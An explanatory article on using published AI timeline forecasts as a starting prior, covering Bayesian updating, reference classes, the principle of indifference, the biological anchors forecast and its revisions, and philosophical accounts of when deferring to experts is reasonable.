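# Adopting a Published AI Timeline Forecast as a Prior

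## Forecasting AI arrival without a model of it

Adopting a published AI timeline forecast as a prior means using someone else's probabilities for the arrival of a powerful form of artificial intelligence as the starting point for one's own. Most such forecasts concern one of two milestones. Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Each forecaster defines AGI differently, so a forecast date means little without the definition used.

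Many people need to know when AI will arrive but can't work out a date themselves. A student may be deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate, or a foundation whether to spend its endowment now or over thirty years. A ministry may be drafting rules for an industry that will look quite different once they take effect. Some forecasters use a model, meaning an account of the steps that lead to the milestone, including how much computing power it takes and how fast the supply grows. The student, the foundation and the ministry have no such model, so they have to decide without knowing which research problems remain or how long each will take.

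In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how directly the choice to write a book can depend on when transformative AI arrives. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so if the book would be worthless after that, it keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who put the chance at four in five, it would keep 20%.

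### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution gives the probability that a named milestone will arrive by each future year. Forethought published the one below, which is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. His milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
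| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 27% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2032 | 63% |
| 2036 | 76% |
| some year after 2050 | 90% |

(The rows for 2032 and 2036 add up the chances that Ord lists for each US presidential term, which ends in the following January.)

The median is the year in which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, here 2030. The row for a given date shows the chance of arrival by then, such as 63% by the end of 2032. By subtraction, Kokotajlo puts 13% on the four years from 2033 to 2036 and 24% on everything later. The years between the 10% and 90% rows form his 80% interval, which runs from 2027 to somewhere past 2050.

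Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the milestone is 2028, but he thinks it much more likely than not that 2028 will end without it. Ord uses this to argue against quoting a single number. Most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five, which is not what Kokotajlo means.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

The distribution that a forecaster holds before taking a body of evidence into account is the prior. The one that results from updating on that evidence is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, and Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, set it out in that form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis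 is true than if its rival is. Then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a forecaster starts with Ord's 20% for arrival within five years. An AI company then announces that its systems carry out whole research projects unaided. She judges that such an announcement had a 60% chance of appearing by now if transformative AI is less than five years away, and 30% if it is further off. (Both percentages are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, or 0.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

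A colleague who reads the announcement the same way but started at 50% ends at 67%. Even strong evidence does not always make up for a poor prior. In a medical example from Orloff and Bloom, a positive test is about fifty times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it. Only one person in 200 has the disease, so a positive result still leaves the chance of illness at about 20%. Evidence about AI timelines is seldom nearly that strong, so the choice of prior deserves a lot of care.

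Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. A forecast published after the company's announcement probably already reflects it, so someone who adopts that forecast and then doubles the odds because of the announcement is probably counting it twice.

### The inside view, the outside view and other people's views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking each member to write down how long the textbook would take to finish. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, who had just written down an estimate close to two years, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest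 had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the current team slightly below average. The book took another eight years to finish.

The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the details of their own project, such as its outline and the chapters already written. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. A reference class is a group of past cases treated as similar, and its average result gives a baseline to adjust for whatever is special about the current case. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. However, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in his own anecdote a fluke, and he defends the method only when the reference class is well chosen.

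That proviso is hard to meet for AI. The student and the ministry lack the model that the inside view requires. The outside view requires a class of similar cases, but no one has observed an earlier civilisation building transformative AI. Inventions, research programmes and industrial revolutions all resemble it in some respects, but forecasts based on them give different dates.

A person's independent impression is what they would believe from their own reasoning alone. It can draw on arguments they have heard from others and found good, but not on the bare fact that others hold a view. Their all-things-considered view also gives weight to that fact. For example, someone whose own reasoning points to 2050 may learn that most specialists expect an earlier date, find no new argument in the specialists' writing, and still move to 2042. This is deference, which means adopting another person's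 probability, in whole or in part, because they hold it.

The all-things-considered view is normally the one to use for decisions, since it draws on more information. In conversation, it helps to distinguish that view from an independent impression. Sam Clarke, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), suspected that only a small fraction of people who state timelines have formed an independent impression. Clarke offers "I don’t have independent views and I honestly don’t know who to defer to" as one model of an honest answer.

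### Three ways to get a starting distribution

Someone without a model of how AI will arrive can build a prior from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, does this by combining reference classes with the fact that researchers had not produced AGI by 2020. Anyone can check the inputs and change them. However, the method leaves out nearly everything specific to AI, and its answer changes with the choice of reference class.

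Adopting a published distribution brings in that specific knowledge. The 2020 biological anchors forecast, for example, used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power the milestone would require. Forecasts can also be combined. Ord shows the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and remarks that simply mixing the three would be a reasonable choice. But anyone who adopts a forecast also takes on its author's errors, and usually cannot distinguish them from the author's knowledge.

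The remaining option is to avoid a precise forecast. The mild version is to hold a single, very wide distribution. Ord recommends this to everyone because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own camp is right, and because many of those people hold wide distributions themselves. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The more radical version replaces the single distribution with a range of probabilities, such as "between 10% and 50% by 2035".

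### Why "I have no idea" is not a neutral answer

People can misuse a wide forecast even though it looks like a modest default. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns that a minister who hears that the experts don't know may take it as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. He compares the case to a town beside a volcano, where some experts fear an eruption within a year and others expect ten years or more. The town should have an evacuation plan ready in case the eruption comes early and start on earthworks in case it comes late, because doing neither would also be a bet on a date.

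Probability theory does not provide a neutral default either. The traditional rule for handling ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another. The rule works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but it fails for quantities that can be measured in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the chance that the next cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube also has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, and treating equal ranges of area as equally probable gives 1/4. Doing the same with volume gives 1/8.

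If a forecaster knows only that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away, her forecast depends on which quantity she spreads her probability evenly over. She can spread it evenly over years, or over orders of magnitude, so that the stretch from 1 to 10 years gets as much as the stretch from 10 to 100. She can also spread it evenly over speeds from 1% to 100%, where speed is the share of the remaining distance that researchers cover in a year.

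| Even spread over | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2% | 9% | 29% | about 50 years |
| Orders of magnitude of time | 24% | 50% | 74% | 10 years |
| Speed of progress | 67% | 91% | 98% | about 2 years |

All three rows are ways to represent having "no idea", but they would lead the student with the doctorate to different decisions. The probabilities also depend on the limits she sets. If she raises the upper limit to 1,000 years, the chance of arrival within ten years drops from 9% to under 1% in the top row, and from 50% to 33% in the middle one.

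The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same probabilities. This favours the middle row, which comes out the same whether one reasons in time or in speed. However, Jaynes's rule does not supply the limits, and it applies only if the forecaster knows nothing about the scale of the answer, which is true of few people who have followed AI at all.

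Critics of the principle conclude that real ignorance calls for a range of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as a committee in one's head, each member with a precise distribution of their own. Unlike a single number, a range can distinguish a 50% based on a hundred coin tosses from a 50% based on no evidence. But a committee that contains every possible opinion can never learn, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. If the chance of arrival by 2035 may be anything from 0 to 100%, it may still be anything from 0 to 100% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, because every posterior in that range follows from some member's prior.

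A probability range of 0 to 100% also causes problems for decisions. In a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, a funder can back two projects. The first loses 10 if AGI arrives by 2035 and gains 15 otherwise, and the second has the reverse payoffs. Backing both yields 5 whatever happens. Yet with that range, each project's expected value lies anywhere between −10 and 15, so the funder has no clear reason to accept either. Elga argued that no decision rule for such ranges could forbid turning both down. He later accepted that one rule does, though other philosophers have found that it leads to odd choices in other cases.

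A narrower range mostly avoids this problem. Someone who starts with 10% to 50% and meets the same evidence moves to between 18% and 67%, which is still wide, but the evidence has changed it. The statistician Peter Walley similarly argued that a completely empty prior is of little practical use, but that one that claims only slightly more can lead to reasonable conclusions. The forecaster then has to justify the limits of 10% and 50%, which requires either past cases or the judgement of people who have studied the question.

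## A recorded case: adopting the 2020 biological anchors forecast

Few people who adopt a published AI timeline forecast write down what they took from it and what they changed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did so in 2020, when he adopted the biological anchors forecast in his AI alignment newsletter. Shah and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the forecast, have both since revised their numbers, and others have checked her inputs against several years of data.

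### How Cotra arrived at 2050

In September 2020 Cotra posted a draft report she had written at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. She assumed that a neural network doing about as much computation as a human brain would probably be enough for transformative AI, if someone could train it. Training means adjusting a network, example by example, until it does its task well, and it takes far more computation than running the finished network once. She therefore estimated how much computation training would take, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

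She measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Her median estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. After comparing various machines with their natural counterparts, she raised this to 10^16 for a network built with 2020 methods. She estimated from how language models had improved with size that such a network would need roughly 10^13 training examples. The computation each example takes depends on its horizon, meaning how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months or years for a research project.

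Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, and three more based on other biological quantities. She weighted each of these six anchors by her probability that it described the workable approach requiring the least computation.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Shah's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | not itemised |
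| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 30% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has information | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 0% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 40% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% | not itemised |
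| None of these | | | 10% | not itemised |

(Shah's stated weights leave 20% for the three rows that he did not itemise.)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result about every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model's probability for a given year is the chance that the required computation is affordable by then. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives the resulting probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

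These are dates by which someone could afford the training run. Cotra thought that missing data or regulation could delay transformative AI beyond that point, but that researchers might find a cheaper method and develop it sooner. She guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

### What Shah borrowed and what he supplied

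Shah summarised the report for his readers, made his own estimate in Cotra's public spreadsheet, and adopted the resulting graph, with a few modifications, as his timeline for transformative AI. His median was about 2055. He remarked that he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to adopt its output with only slight edits.

He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that researchers would find such a compact network, or that the usual scaling pattern would hold if they did. He also moved weight towards shorter horizons. He argued that even if a scientist needs a full working year to produce one useful example, that is only 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long-horizon range. These changes made his forecast earlier or left it about the same.

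His other two changes moved the forecast later. He thought Cotra's spending figures were closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. A $1 billion training run in 2025 implied a project costing about $10 billion in all, or some 40% of Google's annual research and development spending at the time. He also expected delays from work to make systems reliable and aligned, and from public backlash. That last concern alone would have moved his median from 2050 to between 2055 and 2060.

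Shah borrowed the forecast's structure: its comparison of required with affordable computation, its use of the brain as a reference point, and its list of anchors. He supplied his own weights, spending forecast and final adjustment. He kept every input he did not dispute, and the rate of algorithmic progress is not among his changes.

He was far better placed to do this than the forecaster this reference is about. He worked in the field and could say why one anchor made sense to him and another did not. Someone without a model of how AI will arrive would have had no grounds for changing any value in the spreadsheet, so their realistic choice was to adopt Cotra's curve unchanged or not use it.

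### The dispute over whether the method could work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that no choice of inputs would help. He argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of computing power can be read off a graph, and he thought that not knowing either of the other two was enough to ruin the forecast.

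Yudkowsky pointed to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, extended the trend in supercomputers, and predicted strong AI for about 2010. The hardware arrived almost exactly on schedule, in 2008, but strong AI did not. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to forecasting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people miss this only because they know so little about how either one does it. Averaging over several anchors with wide margins does not help if none of them is relevant.

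He also tested Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress on the past. He calculated that if the computing power needed for a given result halved every two to three years, algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to publish ways of training networks more than a few layers deep and had no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. Finally, he pointed out that the 2020 report's median of 2050 fitted Platt's law, an old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away.

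Yudkowsky said he didn't know when transformative AI would arrive, but he thought Cotra's dates were probably too late because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with much of this. Shortly before Yudkowsky's attack, he had written *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which he drew on in his reply. In it he concedes that AI will almost certainly not be developed the way the model assumes, through one huge training run on the hardest tasks. He compared the method unfavourably with climate models, which try to include every major factor, but argued that it is useful for setting limits. He reasoned that if people will be able to afford even a wasteful route to transformative AI by some year, and have had decades to look for a cheaper one, it would be surprising if nobody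 had built it by then.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument. An affordable route sets a latest date only if it would work, and he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain would produce a system not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender. Developers have since kept getting better systems by using more computation on descendants of the same design, which supports Karnofsky's view on this point.

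However, the argument from affordability supports only a minimum probability for each date. It gives no reason to think transformative AI won't come earlier, so Karnofsky needed separate reasons for his 50% ceiling on arrival by 2036. He doubted that 15 years would be enough to assemble the right training data, and noted that long-horizon tasks, if they proved necessary, would still be too expensive. The second reason depends on the growth rates in Cotra's report, so an error in those rates would also affect the ceiling.

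### How both forecasts moved

Shah later moved his median from 2055 to about 2045. He had come to think short horizons would probably be enough, and that AI would speed up its own development before it became transformative. He also expected developers to get a lot of use out of running weaker models many times, which would reduce the training required. Concerns about regulation and reliability partly offset these changes. He also noticed that in 2019, before he read the report, his median had been around 2040, so adopting the forecast had lengthened his timeline by about 15 years.

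Cotra published her own revision in 2022, moving her median from 2050 to 2040 and raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, so she had treated what she learned in two years as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. Her main reason was that she now required less of transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but by 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI would then quickly produce the rest. She had also found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low.

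She attributed most of these changes to further thought and conversation, with events in the world playing a smaller part. Someone who had copied her curve could therefore have followed the news closely for two years without learning that she no longer believed it.

Her more recent forecasts are earlier still. For a milestone somewhat weaker than transformative AI, she has given a 25% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% for those dates.

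### Which inputs failed

By February 2026 Alexander considered a median in the 2050s no longer plausible. He traces the error in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* using a successor model. Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's framework in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with measurements and projections from the research group Epoch AI, and the model then gave 2030.

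In Cotra's long-run trends, spending grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, computation per dollar by 1.3, and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3. Multiplying these gives growth of about 2.4 times a year in effective computation for the largest training run. Epoch's figures are 3.6 for computation and 3.0 for algorithms, or 10.7 in total. Alexander gives Cotra's total as 3.6, but this appears to be a slip, since 3.6 is Epoch's figure for computation alone.

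A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve factors of ten.

| Growth rates | Total growth per year | Years to cover the distance | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's rate for computation | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's rate for algorithms | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
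| Epoch's | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings on growth and the steep rise in spending that she expected before 2025, so its exact agreement with her median is luck. But it supports Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones. It also suggests that he is a little generous about the rest of her forecast. Cotra foresaw the spending boom of the early 2020s, but her long-run rate for computation was also too low.

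The algorithmic figure rested mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty and is faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be improved. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. But even halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement per year, which would have brought the rough calculation down to 2045. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component.

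The anchors had attracted most of the ridicule but turned out to matter much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors nearly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Shah worked hardest on the anchor weights, which had little effect on the date, and left the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged. He also lowered the spending forecast, one of the inputs Cotra had got nearly right.

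Some of Alexander's readers doubted his diagnosis and suspected that Cotra had started with a respectable-sounding date. On this account, if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one usable study existed at the time. A reader answered that she did have freedom, since her 2022 revision had shortened the timeline through several other changes. Neither side can settle this, but the possibility is a reason for caution about any forecast with many adjustable inputs.

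Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem that was new to Alexander, who shared it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the brain from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain little information about 2020 algorithms in particular. If he is right, the size of that gap was also poorly known, and correcting the growth rates fixes only part of the model. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about the computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge.

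Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to upset the calculation, but Alexander thinks none has appeared. A critic of Alexander's essay disagreed, pointing to systems introduced since 2024 that improve their answers by computing for longer when used, a source of progress that Cotra did not model. Alexander considers this a kink in the trend, too small to explain a twenty-year error.

The forecast has not yet failed, since transformative AI could still arrive in 2050. In Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an online discussion, one participant defended Cotra on these grounds. Yudkowsky had made a half-serious bet in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The participant judged that Cotra's forecast would be the better one if AI capable of killing everyone came after 2037, and put 55% on its coming before then. The evidence so far has shown that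 a set of growth rates was wrong, and with them the reasons for choosing 2050.

### Someone who copied the curve and never revised it

Suppose someone without a model of AI adopted Cotra's curve in 2020 and hasn't looked at it since. Transformative AI has not arrived as of December 2026, so this person must at least remove the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescale the rest. The 2020 curve put about 5% on arrival by 2028, which implies perhaps 4% by the end of 2026. Someone who copied Cotra's 2022 revision, which put about 10% on arrival by 2026, can make the same adjustment.

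| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 curve as published | 8% | 17% | 2052 |
| 2020 curve, given no arrival by the end of 2026 | 4% | 14% | about 2054 |
| 2022 revision as published | 15% | 35% | 2040 |
| 2022 revision, given no arrival by the end of 2026 | 6% | 28% | about 2045 |

Someone who copies a forecast curve can update it without outside help only on the fact that the milestone has not happened yet, which always pushes the date back. Over the same six years, nearly everything else that Cotra and her critics learned pointed to an earlier date. A student who relied on the 2020 curve today would put the chance of transformative AI arriving during a five-year doctorate at about 5%, while Ord puts it at about 20%.

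Although the curve stretched from 2031 to beyond 2100, it gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised this in his analysis of the report. Cotra had entered the price and algorithmic trends as fixed values, so the final distribution did not include her uncertainty about them.

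One participant in Yudkowsky's 2025 discussion, whose account of his career matches Shah's, still considers biological anchors a bad way to forecast timelines, but better than any other. He wrote that when the best available argument is that shaky, directly adopting its distribution is usually a mistake, but making a large update because of it need not be. Someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot in response to the first argument that has some connection to reality.

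Another participant doubted even this. He said weak arguments for 2050 would probably have turned up whatever the true date was, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should count for little. The first participant replied that he gave the framework a moderate chance of being a good way to think about the problem, though he expected many of its details to change. How far to move therefore depends on how likely the framework is to be sound, which is hard to judge without a model of AI.

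That person could still have saved Cotra's spreadsheet along with the curve. It listed her inputs separately, and she had said which one she had studied least. With the spreadsheet, they could have entered Epoch's growth rates when those appeared, without understanding much about neural networks, instead of having to find a new forecast.

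## When a published forecast deserves deference

Someone who copies a forecast unchanged is treating its author as an expert, in a sense that philosophers have made exact. Let A be an event, such as the arrival of AGI by 2035. The deference principle is then:

your probability for A, given that the expert's probability for A is x, should be x

A reader who treats Cotra this way moves to 10% on learning that she gives 10%, and would have moved to 60% if she had given 60%. The philosopher Haim Gaifman defined an expert as someone whose probabilities you adopt as soon as you learn them. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, remarks that this definition is little help in identifying experts. It describes an attitude but gives no conditions under which that attitude makes sense.

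Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two kinds of trust involved in deferring to a forecaster. When he defers to his local weather forecaster, he assumes that she has all the information he has and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it. But she may lack a fact that he knows, or she may have excellent data and be too drunk to interpret it. And if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would decide that she was crazy. He concludes that complete deference is rarely reasonable.

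To treat a published forecast as one more piece of evidence and update on it in the usual way, a reader has to judge how likely this forecaster was to publish exactly 30% if AGI is coming by 2035, and how likely if it isn't. She also needs her own prior for AGI by 2035, which is what she was hoping to get from the forecaster. Roussos doubts that real people have such opinions about things they have barely heard of. His example is a weather app that gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. He would let people take the expert's number as their new probability, whatever they thought before. Deferring in this way is much easier than updating, but it assumes the forecaster is competent.

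### Database experts and analyst experts

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper about how beliefs should follow objective chances, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of experts, who deserve trust for different reasons. A database expert knows more than you do, while an analyst expert is better than you at judging what a given body of evidence supports, whether or not she has more of it. The distinction fits AI forecasters well. An employee of an AI company who has seen unreleased systems is a database expert on those systems, but may still be bad at using that knowledge to predict a date. A professional forecaster who reads only public sources may be an analyst expert.

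With a pure database expert who reasons as well as you do, copying the number is fine, because her evidence includes all of yours. An analyst may lack something you know, and then copying her number throws that knowledge away. Elga's example is a man who has secretly been seeding the clouds. His forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. If X is everything you know and she doesn't, the rule becomes:

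your probability for A, given that the analyst has a certain set of probabilities, should be the probability they give to A conditional on X

Suppose an official at an energy ministry wants to use a forecast that puts 30% on AGI by 2032. He knows of a confidential plan to restrict electricity for new data centres. The forecaster doesn't, but she has considered the possibility. She puts a one-in-six chance on such restrictions, and thinks the chance of AGI by 2032 is 20% with them and 32% without. (All these numbers are invented.) Her 30% is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

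1/6 × 20% + 5/6 × 32% = 30%

The official knows that only one of these cases is still possible, so he should use 20%. He also uses her estimate of the size of the effect, since she is the better judge of how much electricity matters. If she had already known about the plan, her 30% would have taken it into account and he would have had no reason to adjust it. The rule therefore also helps him avoid counting the same evidence twice.

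Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* calls evidence "admissible" if learning it should not change how you defer to an expert. Whatever the expert already knows is normally admissible, since it would be odd to stop trusting her once you learned her reasons. For a published forecast, this covers most of what was public when the author finished it. Later news and your private knowledge are usually not admissible, and call for using the author's probabilities conditional on that evidence.

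Forecasters seldom publish those. Most give a single curve, so the official would have to guess the 20% himself, which is the kind of judgement he wanted the forecaster to make for him. Cotra's spreadsheet is an exception, because readers could rerun it with their own inputs.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The deference principle has a technical flaw that matters for AI, where few serious forecasters are sure that their own forecast is the one to trust. Suppose you want to defer to whoever is best informed about AI, and that person is only 70% sure that she is the best informed. If you assume that she is and adopt all her opinions, you must be 70% sure that she is the best informed. But your assumption also requires you to be 100% sure. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to show that nobody can follow the principle in full with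 an expert who might have such doubts.

An earlier repair, which Hall among others defended, was to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if someone told her that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their counterexample there are two possibilities, and whichever is true, the expert gives it only 20%. Since her opinions differ between the two cases, telling her which opinions are the expert's also tells her which case she is in. Once told, she is always right, so she still qualifies as an expert under this rule, even though anyone who bet according to the probabilities she actually holds would lose every time.

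Their own proposal starts from decisions. You defer to someone if, whatever choice you faced, you would rather have it made with her probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust, which must hold for every quantity X and every threshold t:

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, should be at least t

The same must hold with "at most" in both places. X can be a number of years, the payoff of a bet, or an event (which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't). So if you totally trust a forecaster and learn that she puts at least 60% on AGI by 2040, your own probability should be at least 60%. Total trust is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

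You can trust someone in this sense without copying her numbers. The blog post *local trust*, which is based on the paper, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose probability for rain is always 0, 25, 75 or 100%. You start at 40%. When Alice says 75%, you move to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather base your bets on Alice's probabilities than on your original 40%, but using your 70% is better still. Trust can also be limited to a subject. A chip designer may deserve trust on the price of computing power but not on how governments will react to AI.

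*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly concludes that the output of AI systems that outperform human experts should count as one reason among others and should not replace the user's own judgement. But a user can only weigh a forecast against other reasons if she has some. The student with the doctorate has no idea whether a given forecaster tends to predict too early or too late, so she has no basis for adjusting 75% to 70%.

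Total trust is in one respect an easy test to pass, because she compares the forecaster only with her own unaided guess. But a well-informed forecaster can fail it by being too sure. If someone tells her 95% and she thinks the real chance is more like 60%, given how often confident predictions about AI have gone wrong, she shouldn't let that person's probabilities decide whether she keeps paying into a pension. Forecasters who pass the test can also disagree with one another.

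### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis argued for deferring as a general policy in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He holds that when you form your all-things-considered view, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge. On most questions you are not especially well placed, so he thinks you should believe roughly what the experts as a group believe.

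Elga's paper supports this with an argument about two friends who consider each other equally good judges. They watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that he was right. After enough races he will be almost certain that he is the better judge, without having been told any of the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each should have given the other's verdict equal weight. More generally, you should weight a person's opinion by how likely you would have thought them to be right before you considered the question yourself. Someone without a model of AI would expect to be wrong in most disagreements with people who have studied it, so she should move nearly all the way to their view.

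Elga does not think this forces people to give up every controversial opinion. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. Disagreements about AI timelines also depend partly on other disputes, such as how far today's methods can go and whether economic growth can speed up greatly. People with firm views on those matters can use them to discount forecasters they disagree with. The student has no such views, so she can't discount forecasters this way.

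Modesty also raises a logical worry, because philosophers disagree about it, and a modest person who respects its critics seems bound to become less modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes any view on which one must always yield when others disagree. The problem doesn't affect a view that recommends yielding on many subjects but not on disagreement itself, and the student needs only such a view to defer about AI.

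### Objections to deferring about AI

Meteorologists have earned trust in a way that no AI forecaster has. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone can check this for rain, because each day it either rains or doesn't. AGI will arrive once at most, and Roussos concedes that calibration is no help with one-off events. But he points out that people regularly defer to experts who are not perfectly calibrated, and thinks they can be right to do so. If you don't know which way an expert errs, you can still expect to do better with her number than with your own.

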